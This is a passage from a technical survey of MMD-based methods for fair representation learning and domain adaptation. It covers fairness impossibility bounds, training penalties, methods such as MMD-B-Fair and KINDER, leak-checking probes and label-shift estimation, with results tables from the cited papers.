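If the base rates differ, ω must be zero. With a characteristic kernel, this means that group b's features have the same distribution for both outcomes, and separation implies the same for group a. The features therefore contain no information about the outcome. Matsui Smola and Smola call this the impossibility of fair feature learning. This result requires unequal base rates, unlike their theorem on finite lists of requirements. Bargh and colleagues likewise find that, for yes-or-no decisions, independence and separation are compatible only if base rates are equal or the classifier is random.

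The approximate version follows by taking lengths. Let ε = ‖δ‖ be the violation of independence and ρ the larger of ‖δ₁‖ and ‖δ₀‖, the violation of separation. Rearranging the decomposition and applying the triangle inequality gives

|p_a − p_b| · ‖ω‖ ≤ ε + p_a ρ + (1 − p_a) ρ = ε + ρ.

The second version of the decomposition gives the same bound for group a's signal. With base rates of 0.6 and 0.4, features with a signal of 0.5 must have violations that add up to at least 0.1. Both flags in the first table reach this minimum, Flag 1 with ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0, and Flag 2 with ε = 0 and ρ = 0.1.

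One simple way to move along the limit is to start with features that satisfy separation and replace them with a fixed value for a random half of all people. This halves every difference between distributions, so Flag 1 would have ε = 0.05 and a signal of 0.25. The method works up to the largest signal that features can have with exact separation. Beyond that, a designer has to give up some separation, and how much depends on the data.

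### Experiments on Adult, COMPAS and ACS

Matsui Smola and Smola trained three kinds of fair feature encoder on the datasets described earlier and fitted a classifier to each set of features. They measured ε as the gap in positive rates, ρ as the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates, and the signal as the absolute difference between the true positive rate and the false positive rate. Every result lay below the limit, most well below it. The inequality is algebra and holds for any classifier on any set of rows, so, as they note, these results are not evidence for the theorem. The plots do show how much more unfairness these methods allowed than their signal required.

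They also computed the best possible decisions from a score, using a separate randomized threshold for each group. The table gives the largest signal obtainable with exact separation, and the violation of independence that this signal requires. The last column compares the total violation on new data with the limit.

| Dataset | Base-rate gap | Largest signal with separation | Required violation | Violation on new data, relative to the limit |
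|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.199 | 0.633 | 0.126 | 1.09 |
| COMPAS | 0.132 | 0.306 | 0.040 | 1.87 |
| ACS | 0.086 | 0.636 | 0.055 | 1.005 |

On ACS, a rule fitted to one set of rows clearly stayed near the limit on others. The excess on Adult and COMPAS was within the range expected by chance (p = 0.11 for both), but the COMPAS test was weak and would have passed a rule with 2.4 times the minimum violation. A different method of averaging over the ten random splits gave p = 0.045 for both datasets, and the researchers chose between the two methods after seeing the figures.

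### The cost in errors

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove a related bound on error rates that needs only independence. If a classifier gives positive predictions to a share r of a group with base rate p, its error rate in that group is at least |r − p|. Independence makes r the same for both groups, so

error in a + error in b ≥ |r − p_a| + |r − p_b| ≥ |p_a − p_b|.

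If a classifier predicts positives at the same rate in two groups with base rates of 0.6 and 0.4, its error rates on the two groups add up to at least 20%, so at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more. If the positive rates differ, the bound on the sum falls by the size of the gap. Zhao and Gordon also give a version for features, which subtracts the total variation distance between the groups' feature distributions. An analyst can't use MMD in its place, because total variation may be large even when MMD is small.

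They trained networks on Adult, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women had high incomes, with increasing pressure to hide sex from the features. The gap in positive rates fell from 0.189 to 0.028, while the sum of the error rates rose from 0.275 to 0.360. The bound explains little of that rise, because at a gap of 0.028 it only requires the sum to be at least 0.169, and the original network's sum was already higher. An intermediate setting achieved most of the reduction in the gap with a much smaller rise in error, reaching a gap of 0.032 with a sum of 0.295.

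Under separation, Matsui Smola and Smola derive a different bound. If p is the overall base rate and Δ the gap in positive rates, the overall error rate is at least

min(p, 1 − p) · (1 − Δ/|p_a − p_b|).

For Flag 1 and groups of equal size, this is 0.5 · (1 − 0.1/0.2) = 25%, which equals the flag's error rate. If a decision satisfies separation and has no gap in positive rates, it can do no better than always predicting the more common outcome.

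### Asking for separation only

When base rates differ, one option is to stop requiring that features be independent of group. Parikh and colleagues compared a standard model with models whose features were trained to match across groups, either overall or within each outcome. AUC here measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones.

| Dataset | Features | AUC | Gap in positive rates | Equalized-odds gap |
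|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Standard | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Adult | Matched overall | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Adult | Matched within outcomes | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Dutch census | Standard | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Dutch census | Matched overall | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Dutch census | Matched within outcomes | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Communities and Crime | Standard | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Communities and Crime | Matched overall | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
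| Communities and Crime | Matched within outcomes | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

Matching groups overall made the equalized-odds gap worse on all three datasets and reduced accuracy far more than matching within outcomes did. Matching within outcomes worked well on Adult but failed on Communities and Crime. It made little difference on the Dutch data, where the standard model was already close to separation.

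*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) adds a training loss that weights both outcomes equally, and aims for similar overall error rates as well as separation. When the groups have equal true and false positive rates, their overall error rates differ by the base-rate gap times the difference between the false negative and false positive rates. For Flag 1, the overall error rates differ by 0.2 · 0.1 = 0.02.

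Separation also has drawbacks. It conflicts with calibration by group. Among the scans that Flag 1 marks, 80% of those in group a show pneumonia, compared with 64% in group b, so a doctor should interpret the same flag differently in each group. Separation can also limit how well a rule predicts outcomes in the group where they are easier to predict. On Adult, the best threshold rule has a signal of 0.633 in one group and 0.730 in the other, and exact separation limits both to 0.633.

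Parikh and colleagues also point out that sick patients may be more severely ill in one group than in another. Matching the features within outcomes then forces patients of different severity onto the same features and hides a difference that doctors need. If the data include severity, an analyst can condition on it with the methods for many-valued outcomes. Finally, separation depends on the outcome, so features that satisfy it for one task may violate it for another.

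### Accepting a stated amount of unfairness

The other reply is to choose how much of each violation to allow. Matsui Smola and Smola describe this as a budget. With a base-rate gap of 0.2 and a total allowance of 0.05, the signal can't exceed 0.25. They suggest basing the choice on the setting, since a court might care most about equal error rates and an employer about hiring from both groups at the same rate. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) applies the idea to the gap in positive rates, using a method designed to keep that gap below a chosen limit with high confidence. If labels for the later task are available, the method extends to equalized odds by applying the limit within each outcome.

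A limit stated as an MMD is hard for anyone outside the field to judge, because its meaning depends on the kernel. For a system that makes one kind of decision, the designer can instead state the limit as a difference in approval or error rates.

The choice between the two replies depends partly on how much one trusts the recorded outcomes. Separation treats them as accurate, even if bias affected who was diagnosed or arrested. Independence doesn't use them. Bargh and colleagues say this is why many legal and professional frameworks have adopted it, and they recommend checking whether the groups' base rates differ before relying on it.

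## Training a network so that groups have similar features

A designer who has chosen between independence and separation can build that choice into training. The simplest method adds the squared distance between the groups' features to the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

total loss = task loss + β · MMD².

The task loss measures prediction errors, and the weight β sets how many extra errors the designer accepts for a smaller distance between groups. The designer can compute MMD² between whole groups to encourage independence, or compute it separately for each outcome and add the results to encourage separation. Encouraging separation removes less predictive signal when base rates differ.

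### The penalty during training

A training program repeats four steps thousands of times:

1. Draw a batch of inputs from both groups.
2. Compute their features with the network's current weights.
3. Compute the task loss, and the MMD² between the two groups in the batch.
4. Adjust all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the total loss.

The last step uses the gradient of the penalty. For a Gaussian kernel and the biased estimator, the gradient with respect to the features xᵢ of a member of the first group is

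(2/m) · ∇w(xᵢ), where w(t) = (1/m) Σⱼ k(xⱼ, t) − (1/n) Σⱼ k(yⱼ, t).

Here w is the batch's estimate of the witness function, before division by the MMD. Training moves each member down the slope of w, toward members of the other group and away from members of its own.

The pull between two vectors at distance d is proportional to d · exp(−d²/(2σ²)), which is largest at d = σ. At d = 5σ it is about 30,000 times weaker. If the groups start far apart relative to the bandwidth σ, the penalty is large but its gradient is almost zero, so training can't reduce it.

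Features also change scale during training, so a fixed bandwidth can become unsuitable. Worse, a network can lower the penalty just by shrinking its features, as the earlier comparison of layers showed. With σ = 1, dividing the feature by 10 lowers the MMD² between N(0, 1) and N(1, 1) from 0.177 to 0.0097. The next layer can undo this change, and the best classifier still has an accuracy of 69% in predicting the group.

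To keep the network from lowering the penalty by shrinking its features, one can standardize the features over both groups together before computing the penalty, or reset the bandwidth σ to the median distance in every batch. If σ is treated as a constant in the gradient, the gradient still favors shrinking, but the smaller σ in the next batch cancels the resulting drop in the penalty. Using several bandwidths at once also makes it harder to lower the distance by moving the difference between the groups to another scale.

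### Batches with few minority members

If a group makes up 5% of the data, a batch of 64 contains about three of its members on average. The unbiased estimator is undefined in the 16% of batches that contain fewer than two.

The biased estimator still works, but training can also lower it by making members of the same group more alike, which shrinks its upward bias without improving fairness. For two groups of 3 and 61 members, both drawn from N(0, 1), with σ = 1, the bias is 0.148, nearly as large as the true distance between N(0, 1) and N(1, 1).

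The usual solution is to draw equal numbers from each group for the penalty. In *FnRGNN*, Park and Lim (2025) sampled 500 members per group. Their network predicts a number for each node of a graph, such as a user of a social network, from the data of the node and its neighbours. They added a Gaussian MMD² penalty on the node features, gave less weight to links between groups, and matched the groups' distributions of predictions.

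Removing only the MMD penalty raised the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' predictions from 0.0018 to 0.0036 on data from the Slovak social network Pokec, and from 0.007 to 0.056 on data from 403 basketball players. It also raised the prediction error on all four datasets. The evaluation covered only the predictions, so these results don't show how much the node features still reveal about the group.

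### The variational fair autoencoder

*The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (Louizos, Swersky and colleagues, 2015) presented an early and influential design. An autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an input into features, and a decoder, which reconstructs the input from those features. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder produces a normal distribution for each input, and the features are drawn at random from that distribution.

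Louizos and colleagues also gave the decoder the group label, so the features don't need to encode it. They added a layer that ties the features to the outcome, to keep them useful for prediction. But if the outcome is correlated with the group, features that predict the outcome also contain information about the group. The MMD penalty is meant to remove the group information that remains. They computed the penalty with 500 random Fourier features on batches of 100. With more than two groups, they compared each group with the whole population.

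To check the result, they trained two kinds of probe on the features: a logistic regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can find nonlinear patterns. On Health, a set of 147,473 insurance records with age as the protected attribute, both probes recovered age group from the features of the autoencoder trained without the penalty. When the penalty was added, only the random forest did better than chance. The task was to predict hospital admission, and since only 15% of patients were admitted, every method predicted "no" for everyone. Accuracy on this task therefore does not measure whether the features stayed useful.

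The experiment on photographs of 38 people's faces is more informative. The groups were five lighting directions, and the task was to recognize the person.

| Features | Random forest finds lighting | Logistic regression finds lighting | Person recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pixels | 95% | 96% | 78% |
| Variational fair autoencoder | 44% | 57% | 85% |

Removing some of the information about lighting improved recognition, as expected when an attribute is irrelevant to the task. But guessing among five equally common lighting directions would be right only 20% of the time, so the features kept a good deal of information about lighting despite a heavily weighted penalty.

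They also found that the features were less revealing when they were drawn at random from the distribution instead of set to its mean. Anyone who can run the encoder repeatedly could undo this protection by averaging many draws to remove the noise.

### Features for tasks not yet known

One reason to penalize group differences in features rather than in decisions is that the features can be reused. If the features have the same distribution in both groups, so does the output of any model built on them. Oneto, Donini and colleagues tested this in *Exploiting MMD and Sinkhorn Divergences for Fair and Transferable Representation Learning* (2020) by training one set of features on many tasks together. They minimized the average over tasks of the prediction loss plus a penalty, γ times the distance between men's and women's features. Each task had its own linear predictor on top of the shared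 features. Another penalty kept all the weights small, which limits how far the network can reduce the distance by shrinking the features and then scaling them back up with later weights.

They tried three distances: the gap between group means, the Gaussian MMD², and the Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed relative of the Wasserstein distance. The tasks were to predict exam scores at 139 London schools, grades in ten exams at the University of Genoa, and film ratings from MovieLens. To simulate a new task, they left one task out, trained the features on the rest, froze the features, and fitted a predictor for the omitted task without a fairness constraint.

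The table gives the error rate on the new task and then the gap between men and women in how often the model predicts each value. The comparison includes two adversarial methods, one by Madras and colleagues and one by Edwards and Storkey, which train the features so that a second network fails to predict the group from them.

| Method | School | University | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 7.7%, 0.088 | 9.1%, 0.175 | 7.9%, 0.128 |
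| Adversarial (Madras and colleagues) | 12.9%, 0.023 | 12.9%, 0.160 | 11.4%, 0.018 |
| Adversarial (Edwards and Storkey) | 13.4%, 0.032 | 11.0%, 0.101 | 11.5%, 0.022 |
| Equal means | 9.9%, 0.018 | 11.7%, 0.136 | 10.3%, 0.012 |
| Gaussian MMD² | 10.1%, 0.017 | 11.9%, 0.126 | 10.1%, 0.009 |
| Sinkhorn divergence | 10.2%, 0.017 | 11.6%, 0.115 | 9.8%, 0.008 |

On School and MovieLens, the Gaussian penalty cut the gap by 80% or more but raised the error by about two percentage points, and it beat both adversarial methods. On the University data, Edwards and Storkey's method had both a lower error and a smaller gap, although Oneto and colleagues conclude that their own methods outperform the alternatives. The Gaussian kernel did little better than matching the means, probably because the predictors on top were linear.

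### Minimizing the power of a test

The size of an MMD² is hard to interpret, which makes its weight hard to choose. In *MMD-B-Fair*, Namrata Deka and Danica Sutherland replace the MMD² with the power of a test. They look for features that let a test distinguish between outcomes but not between groups.

Minimizing power turns out to be harder than maximizing it, as Liu and colleagues do when they train a kernel. In large samples, the power of the ordinary test is about

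Φ((MMD² − c/m)/s),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, c/m is the test's threshold, and s is the standard deviation of the estimate. To maximize power, one can ignore the threshold and maximize MMD²/s, because that ratio dominates when the sample is large and the groups differ. To minimize power, one can't. Without the threshold, the formula never falls below 0.5, even when the groups are identical and the true rejection rate is 5%.

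The threshold also changes as the features change. Estimating it by shuffling labels at every training step takes perhaps a hundred times as many matrix operations. Deka and Sutherland tried this and found that training rarely reduced the estimated power below about 0.5, because the threshold and the distance were computed from the same members and changed together. Using separate members for each helped but halved the effective batch size.

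Their solution is the block test described earlier, which averages estimates from b blocks of B members per group. The average is close to normal, so the threshold is always 1.645 standard deviations at the 5% level, and the power is about

Φ(√b · MMD²/s_B − 1.645),

where s_B is the standard deviation of the estimate from one block. This equals 5% when MMD² is zero, and it requires no shuffling. The program doesn't actually split the batch. It estimates MMD² and s_B from all the members and puts them into the formula.

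Training then minimizes the power for the groups minus the power for the outcomes, plus an ordinary classification loss. Since power can't exceed 1, separating the outcomes further gains little once a test can easily tell them apart, and training concentrates on the groups. When Deka and Sutherland penalized MMD²/s directly, the features became perfectly fair, but the classifier did no better than chance. They use Gaussian kernels with a range of bandwidths and penalize the highest power among them, to stop the network from moving the group difference to a scale that one kernel misses.

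They trained features to predict mortality risk from the Heritage Health records and then used them, unchanged, to predict five medical conditions. The groups were defined by age. The table shows averages over the five conditions, and the gap is the difference in positive rates between groups.

| Features | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (Madras and colleagues) | 66% | 0.48 |
| Adversarial, within outcomes | 66% | 0.35 |
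| Limited mutual information with the group | 60% | 0.01 |
| Matched averages of sigmoid functions | 71% | 0.29 |
| *MMD-B-Fair*, whole groups | 70% | 0.21 |
| *MMD-B-Fair*, within outcomes | 69% | 0.11 |

The version that compares groups within outcomes gives the best compromise here. Some caution is needed in comparing it with the adversarial methods, because each of them has the same gap, to a tenth of a percentage point, on all five conditions, which is surprising for five separately trained classifiers.

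### Removing directions with KINDER

A penalty only discourages group differences, and its effect depends on β. Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *KINDER*, instead remove differences with a projection placed between the encoder and the rest of the network:

1. Map each feature vector to between 128 and 1,024 random Fourier features, which approximate a Gaussian kernel.
2. Average these within each group. A running average combines the new batch with earlier ones, so a group with three members in the current batch still has a usable average.
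3. Subtract the overall average from each group's average and stack the results as the rows of a matrix. A singular value decomposition of this matrix finds the perpendicular directions along which the group averages differ.
4. Remove those directions from every member's Fourier features, and pass on what remains.

With two groups, the only direction to remove is the difference between their averages, which is the witness function expressed in Fourier features. If w is that direction scaled to length 1 and X is a member's Fourier features, the cleaned vector is X − ⟨X, w⟩w. Once the designer has fixed the directions, the network no longer needs group labels.

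Groups with equal averages can still have different distributions, so the method can also remove directions in which the groups' covariances or higher moments differ. Mogharabin and colleagues tested this on Moji, a set of tweets in African American and standard English. They measured dependence on dialect with a Gaussian-kernel statistic that, for two groups, is proportional to MMD². The table scales this statistic so that its value before any removal is 1.

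| Moments matched | Directions removed | Dependence on dialect | Gap in means | Relative change to the features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.975 | 0.998 | 0.16 |
| First and second | 3 | 0.687 | 0.679 | 0.36 |
| First to third | 4 | 0.433 | 0.563 | 0.54 |

Matching only the averages left almost all of the dependence. The third column is puzzling, because removing the single direction in which two averages differ should close the gap between them. A mismatch between the running averages and the evaluation data could explain it. Matching more moments helped, but after matching three, 43% of the dependence remained and the features had changed by about half their length.

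KINDER's results on prediction tasks are mixed. For hospital deaths in the MIMIC-IV intensive-care data, the race gap, an average of four fairness measures, fell from 23.2 to 15.4 points in the main comparison but rose from 20.6 to 22.1 over three random seeds, with a standard deviation of 8.3. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 41.7 to 46.2. On 396,189 online biographies labelled with 28 occupations, again over three seeds, the F1 score of the worse-off gender rose from 66.4 to 71.7, and the typical gap in true positive rates fell from 19.6 to 14.3 points. LEACE, a simpler linear method, reduced that gap further, to 13.0, but with lower accuracy. For length of stay in intensive care, KINDER lowered the average error but slightly raised the error for the worst-off combination of race, sex and age.

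The strongest theoretical claim is that the cleaned features are fully independent of the group, and it rests on a structural assumption. Each member's features must have the form

Z = A_g W + b_g,

where W is a hidden vector with the same distribution in every group, and the matrix A_g and the shift b_g depend only on the group g. Take two members of different groups with the same W. Their features differ by (A_g − A_h)W + b_g − b_h. If the projection removes every direction in which such differences can lie, both members end up with the same cleaned vector, which depends only on W. Since W is independent of the group, the cleaned features are too.

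If the groups differ only by a shift, the projection removes one direction and works well. But if one group's features are twice as spread out in every direction, the differences fill the whole space and the projection leaves nothing. The theorem also concerns the original features, while the algorithm projects Fourier features using estimated averages. Without the assumption, Mogharabin and colleagues prove only that the averages chosen for matching agree after the projection. Full independence then requires those averages to determine the whole distribution, and the earlier theorem on finite lists implies that no such list does so in general.

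### Checking for leaks

The penalty's final value is a poor measure of success because the network was trained to minimize it. A better check is to freeze the encoder and train new probes on its features, using data from people who were not in the encoder's training set.

Several kinds of probe are necessary, since no single kind detects every leak. Louizos and colleagues detected the remaining information in the Health data only with a random forest, but on the face images they detected more with logistic regression than with the random forest. They don't report how small the penalty had become in either case. Even a near-zero penalty would not have ruled out a leak, as in the earlier example where one group always has the value 0 and the other always has 0.1.

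Accuracy can also miss group information in the features when one group is much larger. Suppose 76% of people belong to a group with features N(0, 1) and the rest to one with N(0.5, 1). Always guessing the larger group is right 76.0% of the time, and the best possible classifier is right 76.1% of the time. With a suitable threshold, though, a classifier can reach 60% balanced accuracy. The larger group also makes up 76% of the Health data in *MMD-B-Fair*, where the probes did no better than always guessing that group. This result is weaker evidence of success than the same result on the Adult test set, where the groups are equal in size.

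Deka and Sutherland therefore ran a stricter check. They trained a new kernel on the finished features, because the encoder had adapted to the old ones, and used it to test for a difference between groups with samples of 64. The test detected leaks that the probes' accuracy did not show.

The last check is each group's accuracy. A network can close a gap by becoming less accurate for the group it used to predict better, and the average accuracy over everyone may hide this. The check is unreliable for very small groups. In the three-seed MIMIC-IV results, the lowest accuracy for any combination of race, sex and age was 50.00% in every run, with and without KINDER, probably because the lowest-scoring groups had only a handful of patients.

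### What a small training penalty proves

The earlier error bounds for the MMD apply to a fixed encoder. They fail on the training data because the encoder was trained to make the MMD small on that data. In an extreme case, a large network could memorize the training set and give the two groups matching features there, while still separating the groups among new people.

Uniform concentration results deal with this by bounding the error for all encoders in a class at once, so the bound also covers the one that training selects. Oneto and colleagues prove such a result for encoders with one hidden layer and bounded weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average MMD² on a new task exceeds the average measured on the T training tasks by at most

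C₁LB√(r/T) + C₂√(log(1/δ)/T),

where r is the number of features, L bounds the slope of the activation function, B bounds the length of the inputs, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The bound is useful only when there are many more tasks than features. With ten features, √(r/T) is 0.27 for the 139 schools but 1 for ten university exams, which is already half the largest possible MMD². In line with this, the gap between men and women under the Gaussian penalty was 0.072 on the University tasks used for training and 0.126 on new ones, although the gap also grew on the other datasets.

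*MMD-B-Fair* contains a similar theorem for the estimated power of the block test. As the sample grows, the estimate approaches the true large-sample value for all kernels in the class. The stated error bound is too small by a factor of √(bB), because the slope of Φ(√(bB)·x − 1.645) can reach √(bB)/√(2π), not just 1/√(2π). With eight blocks of eight, the correct bound is eight times larger. The conclusion still holds because the correct bound also shrinks to zero, though more slowly than the stated one.

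KINDER's finite-sample bound assumes a fixed encoder and depends on the size of the smallest group. With two groups and 1,000 members in the smaller one, the bound allows an error of 0.37 in each group's average, even if the running averages are up to date. The average itself can have a length of at most 1.41.

None of these theorems covers a population that differs from the training population, and for a large network the bounds are too loose to be useful. A simpler approach is to set aside some members of each group before training and measure the distance on them afterward. The encoder does not depend on these held-out members, so the ordinary bounds and the permutation test are valid again.

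### Adversaries, fixed targets and guarantees

Training with an MMD penalty is a form of adversarial training in which the adversary is the witness function. A formula gives this function exactly at every step, so training is simpler and more stable than with a neural adversary, which needs its own training and can become outdated as the encoder changes.

A neural adversary can learn which differences matter. It needs no bandwidth, and it can find a pattern in hundreds of features that a Gaussian kernel would barely detect. However, the encoder may learn to fool only that one network. In Deka and Sutherland's comparison, new probes recovered the group with 100% accuracy from the features of Madras and colleagues' adversarial method, even with a heavy fairness weight.

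Published comparisons generally favour MMD, but most of the favourable results come from papers that propose an MMD method. MMD methods also do not always do better. On MIMIC-IV, for example, the adversarial method FR-Train had a smaller gap between the sexes than KINDER (0.3 points compared with 0.9) and about the same race gap, but a lower F1 score (38 compared with 46).

*Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (Sinigaglia, Ceccon et al., 2025) proposes a penalty that compares each group's characteristic function with that of a standard normal distribution, exp(−‖t‖²/2), at randomly drawn frequencies. When the frequencies are normally distributed, the Fourier formula given earlier makes this an MMD² with a Gaussian kernel between the group and the standard normal, so the main new element is the fixed target.

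With the standard normal as a target, the network can no longer reduce the MMD by shrinking its features, because they would stop matching the target. Computation time grows only in proportion to the batch size, and extra groups are easy to add. If two groups are each within an MMD of ε of the target, they are within 2ε of each other. However, the features of every group must now look normal, whether or not that suits the task. Sinigaglia and colleagues also acknowledge that the method becomes less effective with many features, because a reliable estimate then needs far more frequencies.

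On the German credit data, they report a task accuracy of 74.6%, compared with 72.0% for the variational fair autoencoder. A probe guessed the group correctly 69.0% of the time from their features and 71.7% from the autoencoder's, compared with 70% from random features. The dataset has only 1,000 people, so even an accuracy measured on all of them would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the difference between the probe results means little.

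They also offer a version that needs less computation and matches only each feature's mean and variance. If the group means are equal, the best logistic regression for predicting the group is guaranteed to ignore the features. This guarantee doesn't extend to other classifiers. For example, groups A and C from the first section have the same mean and variance, but guessing C whenever the feature is 0 is always right.

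Fair normalizing flows, a 2022 method by Balunović and colleagues, give stronger guarantees by training a separate invertible network for each group. Because the networks are invertible, one can compute the density of the features from the density of the inputs. One can then bound the total variation distance between the groups' features, which limits the gap between groups under any classifier. But the bound relies on estimates of the input densities, so errors in those estimates carry over to it. The method also needs each person's group label whenever it is applied, and that label may be unavailable or illegal to use.

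The 2025 high-confidence method mentioned in the previous section directly limits the gap in positive rates between groups. Any such limit requires data from every group. Suppose a classifier approves half of each group in a new sample, so the observed gap is zero. Showing with 95% confidence that the true gap is below five percentage points still takes about 540 people per group.

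## Measuring and reducing differences between domains

An analyst who measures the MMD between a labelled source domain and a mostly unlabelled target domain usually wants to know how many more errors a model will make on the target. If the distance is large, the model's designer may try to reduce it during training. Both uses rest on a learning-theory bound that Shai Ben-David and colleagues developed between 2007 and 2010.

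### The target-error bound

For any classifier h in a chosen class,

target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + D + C.

D measures how much the domains differ. It is the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in the class, between how often the two disagree on the source and how often they disagree on the target. C is the smallest sum of source and target errors that a single classifier in the class can achieve, and h* is the classifier that achieves it.

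The bound follows from adding three inequalities. On the target, h can be wrong only where it disagrees with h* or where h* is wrong, so its target error is at most the rate of disagreement there plus the target error of h*. The rate of disagreement on the target exceeds the rate on the source by at most D. On the source, h and h* can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors.

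Replacing D with MMD requires the further assumption that the disagreement between h and h*, as a function of the features, belongs to the RKHS and has length at most L. Its averages in the two domains then differ by at most L · MMD. With a source error of 5%, a C of 2%, an L of 3 and an MMD of 0.1, the target error is at most 37%. With an MMD of 0.4, the bound exceeds 100%. The assumption fails for yes-or-no classifiers with a Gaussian kernel, because the classifiers' disagreement is not continuous.

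*Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks* (Long, Cao and colleagues, 2015) gives a version of the bound with 2 · MMD as the distance term. Its proof sketch moves a constant of 2 into C. Since no error rate exceeds 1, a bound with that constant holds trivially for every classifier and is best read as motivation.

C is harder to deal with in practice because estimating it requires target labels. *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which every predictor has the same expected loss in both domains. The features must have the same distribution in both, and each feature vector must imply the same label probabilities. An MMD between unlabelled features can check only the first requirement.

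### Predicting lost accuracy

The distance might correlate with the loss of accuracy even when it doesn't give a useful bound. Kashyap and colleagues tested this for language models in *Domain Divergences* (2021), using 12 measures and 130 adaptation scenarios across three tasks. The family of measures that includes MMD was effective on contextual features, in which a word's vector depends on the surrounding text, but simple comparisons of word frequencies remained strong baselines.

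Such a correlation can help only when the network stays the same. Long and colleagues trained classifiers to tell two image domains apart and found that this was easier with deep features than with raw features. Yet deep networks recognized objects in the target domain far more accurately, so choosing the representation with the smallest distance between domains would have been a mistake. In the transfer from Amazon product photos to webcam photos, a fine-tuned network was right 62% of the time, compared with about 20% for two older methods.

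Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, study what they call provenance shift, a change in the relation between a text's source and its label that an MMD can miss. For example, if one clinic supplies notes chosen because they mention drug abuse, a model may learn to associate that clinic's abbreviations with drug abuse. The model then overestimates drug abuse when the clinic starts sending ordinary notes.

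In their experiments, about 20% of the training texts from one source and 80% from the other had the positive label. They varied these shares in the test data up to and beyond a full reversal, while keeping the overall shares of labels and sources fixed. A model's worst-group accuracy, its accuracy on the group where it does worst, did not reliably predict how it would do on that measure when the mix was reversed. The strength of the link between source and label in the test data was a much better predictor, explaining 86%, 94% and 97% of the variation in worst-group accuracy on three datasets.

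If the label and the source each shift the average features by a fixed amount, reversing the link between them leaves the overall average unchanged. MMD with a linear kernel is then exactly zero, no matter how much accuracy the model loses. A Gaussian kernel can detect the change. For two binary features, one equal to the label and one marking the source, a full reversal gives an MMD² of 0.056 with σ = 1.

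### Estimating the target's class shares

Mean embeddings can also answer a more specific question: how common is each class in the target? Under label shift, where only the class frequencies change, the target's embedding is a mixture of the source's class embeddings,

μ_T = q₁μ₁ + … + q_Kμ_K,

where q_k is the unknown share of class k. An analyst can estimate the shares by finding the mixture closest to the target embedding. Expanding the squared distance and dropping the term that doesn't involve q leaves a quadratic problem:

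minimize qᵀAq − 2qᵀb, subject to q_k ≥ 0 and q₁ + … + q_K = 1.

The entry A_kl is the average similarity between source members of class k and source members of class l, and b_k is the average similarity between source members of class k and target members. Neither requires target labels.

With two classes, setting the derivative to zero gives

q₁ = (b₁ − b₂ + A₂₂ − A₁₂)/(A₁₁ + A₂₂ − 2A₁₂),

which one cuts off at 0 or 1 if necessary. Xu, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift*, use a simulation in which the classes follow N(0, 1) and N(4, 1) and make up 60% and 40% of the target. With σ = 1, A₁₁ and A₂₂ are 0.5774, A₁₂ is 0.0401, b₁ is 0.3625 and b₂ is 0.2550. Then

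q₁ = (0.3625 − 0.2550 + 0.5774 − 0.0401)/(0.5774 + 0.5774 − 0.0802) = 0.6447/1.0745 = 0.60.

The denominator, the squared distance between the two class embeddings, determines how sensitive the estimate is to errors. An error of 0.01 in b₁ changes the share by about 0.01 here. If the classes were N(0, 1) and N(0.5, 1), the denominator would be 0.047 and the same error would change the share by 0.21.

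More generally, no class embedding must be a weighted combination of the others. If the embedding of a third class is the average of the first two, a target containing only that class cannot be distinguished from one split evenly between the first two.

A designer who knows the shares can correct the model without changing its features. If pneumonia rises from 5% of scans to 20%, the designer can weight each pneumonia scan by 0.20/0.05 = 4 and each healthy scan by 0.80/0.95 ≈ 0.84 during training. The designer can also leave the model alone and multiply its predicted odds of pneumonia by 4/0.84 ≈ 4.75, which turns a 30% probability of pneumonia into 67%.

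If the distance left after fitting the mixture is well above the noise, a change in class shares cannot fully explain the difference between the domains. A distance near zero is consistent with label shift but doesn't prove it, because the method uses no target labels.

Xu and colleagues extend the method to many sources, some of which may violate the assumption. They start from a rough estimate q′ and compute, for each source, how much the quadratic objective changes between q′ and a candidate q. They then drop a preset fraction of the sources, choosing which to drop so that the remaining changes vary as little as possible. Minimizing the average objective over the remaining sources gives a new estimate, and the process can be repeated from there. Using the change instead of the objective itself cancels much of the sampling noise, which makes the bad sources easier to detect.

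With m sources of n members each, a fraction ε of bad sources, K classes and N target members, the error is of order

√(ε/n) + √(K/(mn)) + √(K/N),

apart from logarithmic factors. Adding sources reduces the second term but not the first, if the fraction of bad ones stays the same.

In the simulation, with 40 sources of 100 members each, the method came close to an estimate that used only the good sources, even when 40% of the sources were bad. It was less precise when classifying land cover in satellite images of Zurich. The squared error of the estimated shares, averaged over 15 target images, was 0.050, equivalent to overestimating one class by about 16 percentage points and underestimating another by the same amount. The resulting classifiers still had the lowest error rate, 26.5%, compared with 27.9% for a simpler method of discarding sources and 34.9% when all sources counted equally.

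### Adding the distance to a deep network

Correcting class shares doesn't help when the classes themselves look different, as objects do in product photos and webcam photos. In such cases, designers try to train features that match across domains. Ghifary, Kleijn and Zhang (2014) describe their work in *Domain Adaptive Neural Networks for Object Recognition* as the first to use MMD in neural networks. Their network had one hidden layer of 256 units, and they applied a Gaussian MMD² penalty to that layer's values.

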